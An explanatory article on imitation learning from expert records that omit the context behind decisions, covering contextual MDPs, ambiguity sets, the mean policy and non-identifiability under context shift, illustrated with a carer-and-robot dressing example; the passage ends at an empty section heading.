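# Learning from expert data when the context behind the decisions is missing

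## Expert records that omit what the expert saw

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from records of skilled behavior. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define it as acquiring a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, whom they call the expert. Engineers use it when demonstrating a task is easier than writing a formula that measures success. For example, a nurse can dress a patient much more easily than she can score each movement of a sleeve.

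Most imitation methods assume that the expert and the learner see the same things. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, point out that this is rarely true in real systems, because experts often have extra sensors or background knowledge. The records then list what the expert did but leave out part of the reason. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021), in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, give some ordinary causes: privacy rules, features that keep changing in a production pipeline, or a human expert who knew more than anyone wrote down. Whether a policy can be learned from such records depends on what the missing information affects and who can see it once the learner takes over.

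### Policies, reward and ways to imitate

An agent in some *state* takes an *action* and moves to a new state. Its *policy* $\pi$ maps states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. A *reward* is a number that scores each step. The *value* of a policy is its expected total reward over the long run, where a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is commonly multiplied by $\gamma^t$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a set of states and actions with a reward and a transition rule, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) uses these terms to distinguish reinforcement learning, which has the reward and finds a good policy by trial and error, from imitation learning, which has no reward and relies on an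 expert whose behavior is good enough to copy.

The simplest way to copy an expert is *behavioral cloning*, which fits a model to the expert's state-action pairs so that it predicts the action from the state. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, describe it as foundational for large-scale robot control. Cloning is off-policy, meaning the learner never has to run its own policy during training.

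*Occupancy matching* is on-policy. The learner runs its current policy, measures the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair, and adjusts the policy until those shares, called the policy's *occupancy*, match the expert's. Matching occupancy makes sense because, when the reward depends only on state and action, a policy's value is the sum over all pairs of occupancy times reward. Two policies with equal occupancy therefore have equal value, whatever the reward is. Gammelli and colleagues give an approximate version. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the weight vector has length at most 1, and the learner's expected feature totals lie within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, then the two values differ by at most $\epsilon$.

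*DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation, requires an expert who is available during training. The learner acts, the expert labels each state the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken there, and the learner retrains on the old and new data together. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced the method in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* and tested it on a 3D racing game and Super Mario Bros. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the same procedure to agents built on language models.

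### The contextual Markov decision process

In the textbook formulation of Gammelli and colleagues, a dataset can pair each expert trajectory with the context in which the expert produced it, such as a task description or the layout of the room. This section covers records that include the trajectory but not the context.

Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) named the underlying model in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*. They define a contextual MDP as a set of contexts and a function that assigns an ordinary MDP to each context, with the same states and actions throughout. The context stays fixed for a whole episode. Their examples include the course of sugar levels in diabetes patients, which depends heavily on age and gender, and a website whose visitors behave differently according to who they are. Folding the context into the state instead, they argue, would produce one large process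 made of disconnected pieces, since the probability of moving between states with different contexts is always zero. Keeping a separate transition table for each context is more compact and generalizes better.

Hallak and colleagues deliberately assumed no probability distribution over contexts. Tennenholtz and colleagues add one. Their version of the model consists of:

- $\mathcal S$, $\mathcal X$ and $\mathcal A$, the sets of states, contexts and actions;
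- $P(s' \mid s, a, x)$, the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, under context $x$;
- $r(s, a, x)$, the reward, a number between 0 and 1;
- $\rho_o(x)$, the *context mix* where the learner acts, that is, the probability of each context there;
- $\nu(s_0 \mid x)$, the distribution of the starting state;
- $\gamma$, the discount factor.

An episode starts with a context drawn from $\rho_o$ and a state drawn from $\nu$. After that, only the states change. A policy $\pi(a \mid s, x)$ may use the context, and its occupancy within one context is

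$$d^{\pi}(s,a \mid x) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, \Pr{}^{\pi}(s_t = s, a_t = a \mid x).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. Averaging over a context mix $\rho$ gives the overall occupancy $d^{\pi}_{\rho}(s,a) = \sum_x \rho(x)\, d^{\pi}(s,a \mid x)$. The value of the policy is

$$v(\pi) = \sum_x \rho_o(x) \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a \mid x)\, r(s,a,x).$$

A policy's value depends on what it does within each context, but records without contexts give only the average over contexts. The earlier argument that equal occupancy means equal value therefore fails when the reward depends on $x$. Several policies can share the same averaged occupancy, and this set of policies, called the ambiguity set, needs separate treatment.

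The expert records come from a context mix $\rho_e$, which may differ from $\rho_o$. The probability that a recorded trajectory reads $s_0, a_0, s_1, \ldots, s_H$ is

$$P^*(s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_H) = \sum_x \rho_e(x)\, \nu(s_0 \mid x) \prod_{t=0}^{H-1} P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, x)\, \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t, x),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy. For a single context, the term after the sum sign is the usual chain of choices and transitions. The sum then mixes the contexts together and discards the label that said which was which. Since $x$ sits outside the product, every step of one trajectory shares the same hidden context. A whole trajectory therefore carries information that a shuffled pile of state-action pairs does not.

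Tennenholtz and colleagues assume that the expert saw $x$ and followed an optimal policy, so the expert's action can be treated as the best one in that context. Optimality is a strong assumption. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) do not need it in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, but they ask only that the learner do about as well as the expert, however good the expert is. Tennenholtz and colleagues also assume that every context that can occur where the learner acts has positive probability in the records. If a context had no chance of appearing there, no amount of data could reveal what the expert would have done in it. The two mixes of contexts need not be equal, and the learner does not know $\rho_e$.

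### The two-patient example

Suppose, for example, that a carer helps patients get dressed. The carer starts on the left for patients with a weak left arm and on the right for everyone else. The records show only which side the carer chose.

There are two contexts, *weak left arm* and *other*, and two actions, *left* and *right*. There is one state and one decision per episode, so occupancy is the share of episodes that begin on each side. The reward is 1 if the side suits the patient and 0 if it does not. Suppose 60 of the 100 patients in the file had a weak left arm. Then $\rho_e(\text{weak left arm}) = 0.6$, and the file contains 60 entries that read "left" and 40 that read "right". An engineer training a dressing robot receives these 100 entries and has to work out a policy from them. No entry records which kind of patient it was for, and the file does not include the number of patients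 of each kind.

The example is simpler than a real dressing task. A real task has many steps, and the way a sleeve catches on a stiff arm might reveal the context. In the example, the transitions reveal nothing about the context, so the robot can draw conclusions only from the counts.

### Two kinds of covariate shift

Covariate shift means that a model's inputs in use follow a different distribution from its training inputs. In imitation learning, the term covers two problems with little in common. The averaged occupancy $d^{\pi}_{\rho}$ depends on a policy $\pi$ and a context mix $\rho$. It can change because the learner's policy differs from the expert's, or because the context mix differs while the policy stays the same.

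Drift occurs because the learner's policy differs from the expert's. The learner makes a small mistake, reaches a state the expert seldom visited, and makes a bigger mistake because it has little data there. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to stop at a yellow light. In the training data, the previous action predicts the current one almost perfectly, so the learner comes to rely on it, and once the car brakes by mistake, it keeps braking.

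The classic analysis measures how fast such errors compound. Let an episode last $T$ steps, with a penalty of at most 1 per step, and let the clone disagree with the expert with probability $\epsilon$ on the states the expert visits. The clone has $T$ chances to leave the expert's path, and each departure can spoil up to $T$ steps, so the extra penalty can reach about $T^2\epsilon$. DAgger instead trains on the states the learner visits. If a single wrong action adds at most $u$ to the episode's total penalty, DAgger's bound is $uT\epsilon$. With $T = 100$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $u = 1$, the cloning bound is 100, the maximum penalty for an episode, and the DAgger bound is 1.

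How bad drift is in practice is still an open question. Foster and colleagues proved that cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes low probability on the expert's action, needs only linear dependence on the horizon when the expert is deterministic and one policy serves all time steps. Their proof needs *realizability*: the class of policies the learner searches must contain the expert's policy. Continuous control looks worse. A clone there almost never reproduces an action exactly, so it is natural to measure error by the distance between actions instead of the rate of disagreement. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) constructed a case with smooth, deterministic dynamics in which an error of size $\epsilon$ leads to a performance loss on the order of $2^H\epsilon$ over $H$ steps. They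 also found that predicting each action from an observation several steps old partly fixes the problem, because older states have had less time to drift. On 90 simulated manipulation tasks, these delayed policies succeeded 94.0% of the time, against 68.9% for ordinary clones. But part of that gain arises because human demonstrators pause and hesitate in ways that the current observation alone does not predict.

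Tagor and colleagues found that their clone did worse on longer tasks even though they had chosen its inputs carefully. It reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a maze that takes about 300 steps, 71.2% in one that takes about 700, and 30.8% in a task of more than 1,000. Length alone doesn't explain the last figure, because that task also replaces a four-legged robot with a humanoid. Occupancy matching declined more steeply, scoring 84.6%, 13.1% and 0% on the same three tasks, apparently because the learner so rarely got through a long maze that it had little to learn from.

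Context shift, a difference between $\rho_e$ and $\rho_o$, can occur even when the expert makes no mistakes. Suppose the carer in the example moves to a ward where only 40 of every 100 patients have a weak left arm. The carer follows the same rule and treats every patient correctly, but now starts on the left 40 times in 100 instead of 60. A robot that tries to reproduce the old proportions would still aim to start on the left 60 times in 100, and the records don't show that the proportion has changed.

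When the learner sees everything the expert saw and its policy class contains the expert's policy, more data shrinks drift toward zero. Spencer and colleagues note that this fails when there is an unobserved confounder, a hidden variable that affects both what the expert does and what happens as a result. Performance can then stay poor even with infinite data, because unlimited records determine the left-hand side of the formula for $P^*$ exactly but may not determine how the right-hand side splits into contexts. An expert who could label the learner's own episodes would help a good deal. But Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) note in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* that many applications have no such expert available, only a fixed set of records.

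### Who sees the missing variable

Papers on hidden variables in imitation learning often seem to contradict one another, as some prove impossibility and others report good results. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from differences in who can see the variable and when. Three arrangements cover the cases that matter here.

| Arrangement | Expert sees it | Records contain it | Learner sees it when acting | In the two-patient example |
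|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes | The robot can check the patient's arm, but the old file does not mention arms |
| B | yes | no | no | The robot cannot tell which patients have a weak left arm |
| C | no | no | no | A faulty logger sometimes writes "left" for "right" |

Tennenholtz and colleagues study Arrangement A. It arises when a hospital introduces a new assessment form, or when a company may use a customer's profile during a visit but may not store it. The learner may condition on the context $x$, so it can represent the expert's policy and realizability holds. But $x$ is missing from every row of the training data, so ordinary cloning cannot start.

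In arrangement B, only the expert sees the context. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies this case and contrasts it with the one in Tennenholtz and colleagues, where the learner has the hidden variable at test time. This arrangement is common in robotics, where engineers train an expert policy in simulation with full access to the state, then use it to teach a policy that has only the robot's sensors. Such an expert is called a *privileged teacher*. Another example is a human driver who understands more of a street scene than the car's cameras capture. At the start of an episode, the learner cannot act as the expert would because it does not know which context it is in. It may be able to infer the context from the episode so far, because the context stays fixed. If the hidden variable changed at every step and each value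 left a trace for only one step, the learner could never refine its guess.

Shao and colleagues model arrangement C by treating the logged action as the expert's intended action plus a disturbance that the expert did not know about and that can also affect later states. Their example is airline pricing. Staff set profit margins based on the season and upcoming events, which the dataset omits; that part belongs to arrangement B. The prices customers pay also vary with operating costs that the staff did not know when they set the margin, and that part belongs to C. A clone fitted to the logged prices learns the cost-driven changes as if the staff had chosen them. The expert never responded to the disturbance, so it is not a context in the sense used above, and recovering it would not explain any of the expert's choices. It has to be filtered out, which Shao and colleagues can do only under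 added assumptions, chiefly that the disturbance adds to the action and that disturbances far enough apart in time are independent.

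## Finding which policies the records leave open

Suppose the robot of arrangement A, which can check each patient's arm, works on the same ward as the carer, so there is no context shift and $\rho_e = \rho_o$. The engineer can then try any candidate policy on the ward, measure its occupancy and compare it with the occupancy in the file. If the two differ, the candidate is not the carer's policy. The remaining question is how many policies pass this test.

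If the records left nothing out, only one policy would fit them. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) proved in *Matching Multiple Experts*, a paper on imitation in games with several players, that two policies with the same occupancy choose the same actions in every state they visit. This is because the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is the occupancy of the pair $(s,a)$ divided by the total occupancy of $s$. Without the context, the engineer can use the same division to work out from 70 lefts and 30 rights that the carer started on the left 70% of the time, but not with which patients.

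### The ambiguity set

Tennenholtz and colleagues collect the policies that pass the test into the ambiguity set,

$$\Upsilon_{\pi^*} = \Big\{\pi' \in \Pi_{\text{det}} : d^{\pi'}_{\rho_o}(s,a) = d^{\pi^*}_{\rho_e}(s,a)\ \text{ for all } s, a\Big\},$$

where $\Pi_{\text{det}}$ contains the deterministic policies, those that fix one action for each pair of state and context. In the two-patient example there are four of them. The table gives the share of episodes in which each policy starts on the left, and its value, for two different wards. On one, 70% of patients have a weak left arm, and on the other, 50% do.

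| Policy | Weak left arm | Other | Left share, 70/30 | Value, 70/30 | Left share, 50/50 | Value, 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's | left | right | 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reversed | right | left | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always left | left | left | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always right | right | right | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |

On the 70/30 ward, lefts make up 70% of the file, and only the expert's policy reproduces that share, so the engineer can recover it exactly even though no entry records an arm. On the 50/50 ward, the reversed policy matches the file just as well. This policy is catastrophic because it starts on the wrong side with every patient and earns zero.

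Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give a medical example of the easy case in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest, but the dataset omits blood pressure. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behavior, might imply that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the doctors chose badly. A learner who can measure blood pressure and knows that 25% of patients have it low can do much better, because the doctors' rule is the only deterministic one that produces 25% A and 75% B.

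When nearly as many patients have a weak right arm as a weak left one, it takes many records to tell the expert's policy from the reversed one. Suppose 52% of patients have a weak left arm. The expert's policy starts on the left 52% of the time and the reversed policy 48%, and the engineer picks the policy whose rate is closer to the rate in the records. With 100 records, the engineer will pick the wrong policy by chance about a third of the time. Cutting that risk to 2.5% takes about 2,400 records.

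Restricting the search to deterministic policies also rules out many policies that match the file. On the 70/30 ward, a robot that ignores the arm and starts on the left with a random 70% of patients matches the file, but its value is only $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$. A policy that starts on the left with four in seven of the weak-left patients and all of the others also matches, and has value 0.4. An occupancy-matching program that searches over random policies could return either one.

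Excluding randomized policies makes sense if one action is strictly best in each state and context, because an optimal expert then never randomizes. If two actions tie, the exclusion can rule out the policy the expert actually used. Suppose that on the 50/50 ward either side suits the "other" patients, and the carer tosses a coin for each of them. The file then contains 75% lefts. No deterministic policy produces that share, so the ambiguity set is empty.

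### A reward for every member

Theorem 1 of Tennenholtz and colleagues applies when $\rho_e = \rho_o$, $\pi^*$ is an optimal policy, and $\pi_0$ is a member of $\Upsilon_{\pi^*}$. In that case, $\Upsilon_{\pi_0} = \Upsilon_{\pi^*}$. If $\pi_0$ also differs from $\pi^*$, there is a reward $r_0$ under which $\pi_0$ is optimal and $\pi^*$ is not.

The two sets are equal because every member has the same occupancy by definition, so starting from any member gives the same set. If $\pi_0$ had been the expert, the engineer would have found the same candidates.

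For the other claim, take the reward that pays only for $\pi_0$'s own actions:

$$r_0(s,a,x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi_0(s,x), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A learner that follows $\pi_0$ collects 1 at every step, and no policy can do better. A policy that departs from $\pi_0$ in a state and context it reaches collects 0 there, so its value is below 1. The only optimal policies are therefore $\pi_0$ and those that differ from it only in states and contexts they never reach. Since the engineer does not know the reward, $r_0$ could be the true one.

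On the 50/50 ward, the reversed policy is optimal under the reward $r_0 = 1 - r$, which favors starting on the unsuitable side. Tennenholtz and colleagues work through a version with three states. The action moves the agent to one of two final states, and the context determines which one is rewarded. They point out that even a perfect model of the transitions would not help the learner decide between the two policies.

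How much this matters depends on what the engineer knows about the task. The proof allows any reward, including ones a nurse would immediately reject. If the engineer knows one fact about the goal, such as that patients with a weak left arm do better when the robot starts on the left, that fact rules out the reversed policy and solves the 50/50 ward. The theorem applies to a learner that knows nothing about the goal, which is the usual assumption in imitation learning but is rarely quite true of an engineer.

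### Acting on the whole set

A learner that cannot choose between the members can still act on all of them together. Tennenholtz and colleagues propose the *mean policy*,

$$\bar\pi(a \mid s,x) = \frac{\sum_{\pi \in \Upsilon_{\pi^*}} d^{\pi}(s,a \mid x)}{\sum_{\pi \in \Upsilon_{\pi^*}} \sum_{a'} d^{\pi}(s,a' \mid x)}.$$

An easy way to run it is to draw one member of the set at random, with equal chances, at the start of each episode and follow that member until the episode ends. The learner needs a memory to keep track of which member it drew. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) proves that, if future steps are discounted, any policy with a memory has the same occupancy as some memoryless policy. The memoryless policy is constructed with the same kind of ratio, the occupancy of the state-action pair divided by the occupancy of the state.

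The ratio gives more weight to members that visit a state often. Suppose there are only two members and, in some context, one spends 9% of its time in state $s$ and goes left there, while the other spends 1% of its time there and goes right. The mean policy then goes left in $s$ with probability 0.9. Averaging the two policies with equal weights would give 0.5, and the resulting policy would generally have a different occupancy.

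The value of the mean policy is exactly the average of the members' values. Proposition 1 turns this into a bound. Let $\alpha^*$ be the share of members that are optimal and $v^*$ the optimal value. Then

$$v(\bar\pi) \ \ge\ \alpha^* v^* + (1-\alpha^*) \min_{\pi \in \Upsilon_{\pi^*}} v(\pi).$$

On the 50/50 ward, one of the two members is optimal and the other earns zero, so the bound is 0.5. The mean policy, which amounts to tossing a coin for each patient, earns exactly 0.5. The "always left" policy earns the same without using any records, so the records don't help here.

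The set of policies that match the records can grow quickly with the number of contexts. Suppose there are ten equally likely contexts and one decision per episode, with a reward of 1 for the expert's choice and 0 for the other. If the records split evenly between left and right, the expert must have gone left in exactly five contexts. Every deterministic policy that does so matches the records, which leaves $\binom{10}{5} = 252$ of the 1,024 deterministic policies.

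| Contexts in which the member agrees with the expert | Members | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 25 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 100 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The mean policy earns the average value, 0.5. The bound guarantees only 1/252, or about 0.004, because it treats all 251 suboptimal members as if they were as bad as the worst one. The bound is correct but nearly useless when the set is large and most of its members are mediocre.

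The mean policy is also not always the best way to hedge. Suppose the expert goes left in only one of the ten contexts. The set then has ten members, one for each context that could be the exception. The expert's own policy earns 1 and each of the other nine earns 0.8, so the mean policy earns 0.82. Always going right is not a policy in the set, but it earns 0.9 whichever context is the exception. This result depends on every mistake losing the same amount of reward. If the exceptional context carried most of the reward, always going right would be a poor choice because it would always get that context wrong, while the mean policy would get it right one time in ten.

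### Listing the set one policy at a time

To compute the mean policy, the learner needs the members. In problems with many states nobody can check every deterministic policy, so Tennenholtz and colleagues give a search procedure, their Algorithm 3. It measures the difference between two occupancies by their *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences over all entries. The procedure starts with an empty list and repeats these steps:

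1. For each deterministic policy, compute its *mismatch*, the distance between its averaged occupancy and that of the records.
2. Compute its *novelty*, the distance to the nearest policy already on the list. This distance compares occupancies context by context, which is possible because the learner sees the context in its own episodes.
3. Find the policy with the lowest score, where the score is mismatch minus $\lambda$ times novelty and $\lambda$ is a small positive number.
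4. If that policy is already on the list, stop and return the mean policy. Otherwise, add it to the list.

On the 50/50 ward with $\lambda = 0.5$, the expert's policy and the reversed one both have zero mismatch, so the search may pick either one first. If it picks the reversed policy, then in the next round the expert's policy has zero mismatch and a novelty of 1, for a score of $-0.5$. "Always left" has a mismatch of 0.5 and a novelty of 0.5, for a score of 0.25, so the search adds the expert's policy to its list. Both policies on the list now score 0, and the two policies not on it still score 0.25. The search therefore picks a policy it already has and stops.

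A larger $\lambda$ can make the procedure list a policy that contradicts the file. With $\lambda = 2$, "always left" would score $0.5 - 2 \times 0.5 = -0.5$ in the third round and would join the list. Proposition 3 rules this out for small $\lambda$, assuming that $\rho_e = \rho_o$ and that the set is finite. Under these assumptions, there is a threshold $\lambda^* > 0$ such that, for every $\lambda$ between 0 and $\lambda^*$, the algorithm finds all the members in exactly $|\Upsilon_{\pi^*}|$ rounds, not counting the round that returns a repeat. The threshold is the smallest mismatch of any policy outside the set, divided by the largest context-by-context distance between an outsider and a member, so below it an outsider's novelty cannot make up for its mismatch.

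The threshold is 1 on the 50/50 ward. In the ten-context example it is 1/9, since the closest outsiders have a mismatch of 0.1 and can differ from a member in nine contexts out of ten. The learner can't compute the threshold in advance, because the formula refers to the set the learner is looking for. A very small $\lambda$ is safe in theory, but in practice it may make the novelty term smaller than the sampling error in the mismatch.

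The proposition is about the number of rounds, but a single round can require a lot of computation. In a problem with one decision and two actions, finding a member means finding a group of contexts whose probabilities add up to the recorded share of lefts. This is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case.

Unequal probabilities make exact ties rarer but leave many near ties. Ten contexts can form 1,024 groups, each with a total probability between 0 and 1, so at least two totals must be within 0.001 of each other. If two policies each choose left about half the time, but their shares differ by 0.001, telling them apart with the same 2.5% risk takes nearly 4 million records.

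In their experiments, Tennenholtz and colleagues estimated the distances from samples and trained the policies by gradient methods. They tested imitation without reward on RecSim, a simulator in which a program recommends ten documents at a time to a user. The context was 20 user features. With 100 expert trajectories and an unchanged context mix, the learner's score, averaged over five runs, reached the optimum. So a rich context does not always produce a large ambiguity set. The distribution of user features may have helped, since it differed for each feature and was mostly lopsided, which makes the problem more like the 70/30 ward than the 50/50 one.

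### What whole trajectories add

Tennenholtz and colleagues conclude that no member of the ambiguity set can be ruled out, because all members have the same occupancy. But their dataset consists of whole trajectories, which occupancy only summarizes. Laroche and colleagues state that policies with equal occupancy can produce different trajectories. In their example, a policy repeats one action a fixed number of times and then ends the episode. If it repeats the action three times, every episode has four steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the memoryless policy with the same occupancy ends the episode with probability 0.21 at each step, so about a fifth of its episodes last a single step.

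The same gap can determine which policies remain candidates. Suppose the carer makes two decisions per patient, first which sleeve to start with and then which trouser leg. The two kinds of patient are equally common, and the carer starts with the weak side both times. The file contains "left, left" (LL) for half the patients and "right, right" (RR) for the other half. Four deterministic policies have the same occupancy as the file, since each starts with the left sleeve half the time and the left trouser leg half the time.

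| Policy | Weak left arm | Other | Trajectories it produces | Share of decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's | LL | RR | half LL, half RR | 1 |
| Reversed | RR | LL | half LL, half RR | 0 |
| Left, then right for a weak left arm | LR | RL | half LR, half RL | 0.5 |
| Right, then left for a weak left arm | RL | LR | half LR, half RL | 0.5 |

A single LL entry rules out the two policies that switch sides, because they never produce it. Some reward still makes each of them optimal, as Theorem 1 states, but an expert maximizing that reward would have left a file full of LR and RL. The claim that no member can be ruled out holds for a learner that compares only occupancies, as most on-policy imitation methods do, but not for one that compares whole trajectories. With ten decisions instead of two, 1,024 policies match the occupancy, but only two match the trajectories.

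The reversed policy is one of those two, so the learner still cannot avoid a catastrophic policy. The learner can tell from the trajectories that the patients fall into two groups, but not which group has the weak left arm. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) proves a general result of this kind for experts who usually choose good actions but make some random mistakes. It assumes that each trajectory comes from one of several rewards and one of several levels of randomness, that all trajectories share the same known transitions, and that every state is reachable from every other. If the trajectories are long enough, their distribution determines the rewards (in a standardized form), the levels of randomness and the proportion of each combination, but only up to a relabeling of the groups. With two rewards, one level of randomness and five states, trajectories of 19 steps are long enough.

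A learner that knows the groups in principle may still be unable to sort each record into the right one. In simulations on an 80-cell grid, Zhu and colleagues found that adding more trajectories of only ten actions improved the estimated rewards but hardly improved the sorting, while using longer trajectories improved both.

When the context mix is unchanged, the sizes of the groups can supply the missing labels. If 70% of the file reads LL and 70% of the robot's patients have a weak left arm, the engineer can match the LL group to those patients. When the contexts are equally common, group sizes don't help, and a richer task can leave more policies open. Four decisions are enough to give ten equally likely contexts ten different sequences. There are then 3,628,800 ways to assign the sequences to the contexts, and all of them fit the trajectories equally well.

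Transitions that depend on the context also provide labels. Suppose that on the 50/50 ward, the sleeve catches for 10% of patients when the carer starts on the suitable side and for 60% otherwise, and that the file records each catch. The expert's policy produces catches in 10% of episodes and the reversed policy in 60%, so even occupancy now distinguishes the two policies.

With longer episodes, a learner can sort individual records in this way. Kausik, Tan and Tewari (2022), in *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs*, group unlabeled trajectories by how the environment responded to the actions. They assume that, for any two contexts, the trajectories regularly visit some state-action pair whose next-state distribution differs between the two. On a mixture of two gridworlds, their method sorted 96.6% of trajectories correctly on average, compared with 73.2% for a standard method that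 starts from random guesses and refines them. In arrangement A, the engineer can then label each group with its context by running the robot with patients whose arms it can check and comparing how often the sleeve catches.

All of this relies on the context staying fixed for the whole episode. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (Kausik, Lu and colleagues, 2022) addresses the related task of estimating a given policy's value from records that omit a variable which affects the transitions but not the reward. When the variable stays the same throughout an episode and the transitions differ enough between its values, grouping whole trajectories gives estimates that converge to the policy's true value as the data grow. The paper also constructs two environments in which the variable is drawn afresh at every step. They produce identical records, but with ten steps and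 a reward of at most 1 per step, the same policy's value can differ between them by 9.8 out of a possible 10.

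## Testing whether a changed context mix makes imitation fail

Suppose the carer's file comes from the 70/30 ward, where 70% of patients have a weak left arm, but the robot will work on a ward where only 30% do. The robot can still check each patient's arm, so the engineer can measure the new context mix, but the old mix is unknown. The file contains 70% left starts, so the engineer looks for a deterministic policy that produces 70% left starts on the new ward.

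Among the new patients, the expert's policy produces only 30% left starts, "always left" produces 100%, and "always right" produces none. The reversed policy starts on the left with everyone who does not have a weak left arm. That is 70% of the new patients, which matches the file exactly. The reversed policy is therefore the only member of the ambiguity set, but it starts on the wrong side with every patient, so its value is 0. The value would be 0.5 for tossing a coin for each patient and 0.7 for "always right".

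The same file caused no trouble when the robot worked on the carer's own ward, because only the expert's policy matched the file there. The table shows the results for wards in between if the engineer picks the deterministic policy whose left share is closest to 70%.

| Patients with a weak left arm on the new ward | Closest policy | Its left share | Mismatch with the file | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
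| 70% | Expert's | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| 60% | Expert's | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 50% | Expert's and reversed tie | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 or 0 |
| 40% | Reversed | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 30% | Reversed | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

As the wards become less alike, the value stays at 1 until the two kinds of patient are equally common, then drops to 0. The mismatch is as small on the 30% ward as on the 70% ward. An engineer who finds a mismatch of 0.1 can at least suspect that the mix has changed or that the carer sometimes chose at random, but there is no such hint on the 30% ward. Knowing a limit on the shift would help a good deal. For example, the last three rows could not occur if the share of weak left arms had changed by less than 20 percentage points.

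Allowing randomized policies makes the failure less certain but does not fix it. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the robot starts on the left with a weak-left patient, and $q_2$ the same probability for any other patient. On the 30% ward, every policy with $0.3q_1 + 0.7q_2 = 0.7$ matches the file and has value $0.6q_1$. Matching policies therefore have values from 0 to 0.6. The best of them starts on the left with all weak-left patients and with four in seven of the others. It still has a lower value than "always right", which uses neither the file nor the patient's arm.

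### Two experts who leave the same file

Tennenholtz and colleagues turn this kind of failure into an impossibility result, their Theorem 2. It assumes that there are at least as many contexts as actions, $|\mathcal X| \ge |\mathcal A|$, and that the context does not affect the transitions:

$$P(s' \mid s, a, x) = P(s' \mid s, a, x') \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

Under these assumptions, there are two expert policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ that are both non-identifiable and catastrophic. Non-identifiable means that $\pi_1$ has the same occupancy under some context mix $\rho_1$ as $\pi_2$ has under some other mix $\rho_2$. Because the mix behind the records is unknown, the learner cannot determine which of the two policies produced them. Catastrophic means that $\pi_1$ is optimal and $\pi_2$ has the lowest attainable value under some reward, and the reverse holds under another.

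The proof for two actions uses one state, two contexts $x_0$ and $x_1$, and the actions $a_0$ and $a_1$. Let $\pi_1$ choose $a_0$ in $x_0$ and $a_1$ in $x_1$, and let $\pi_2$ do the opposite. Let $d(a_0)$ and $d(a_1)$ be the shares of these actions in the file.

1. If the expert followed $\pi_1$, the mix $\rho_1(x_0) = d(a_0)$, $\rho_1(x_1) = d(a_1)$ produces exactly these shares.
2. If the expert followed $\pi_2$, the mix $\rho_2(x_0) = d(a_1)$, $\rho_2(x_1) = d(a_0)$ produces them too.
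3. Let the reward $r_1$ pay 1 for the action $\pi_1$ would choose and 0 for the other action. Then $\pi_1$ earns 1 and $\pi_2$ earns 0, whatever the mix. The reward $r_2$, which pays for the choices of $\pi_2$, gives the opposite result.

A file with 70% left starts could come from a ward where 70% of patients had a weak left arm and the carer started on the weak side. It could equally come from a ward where 30% had a weak left arm and the carer started on the strong side. Counting the new ward's patients more carefully does not help, because both explanations depend only on the old ward. When the old mix is unknown, the reversed policy can explain the file on every ward, whereas it was a problem only on the 50/50 ward when the engineer knew that the mix had not changed.

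With more actions, the proof rotates the choices instead of swapping them. Suppose a garment allows three starts (left sleeve, right sleeve or head), and there are three kinds of patient, each with a different best start. The file contains 50% left, 30% right and 20% head. There are six ways to pair the starts with the kinds of patient, and each fits the file if the old ward had a matching mix of patients. One pairing is right for everyone, three are right for only one kind of patient, and two are wrong for everyone. As the number of actions and contexts grows, the fraction of pairings that are wrong for everyone approaches $1/e$, or about 37%, and a pairing is right for only one kind of patient on average.

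When there are more contexts than actions, the proof in the 2021 version of the paper gives the extra contexts zero probability in the records, which conflicts with the assumption that the records cover every context the learner will meet. The conclusion still holds, because the mix can divide each action's share among all the contexts that require it. Every context then has positive probability as long as every action appears in the records, and the rotated policy still chooses wrongly in all of them.

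### How much the theorem rules out

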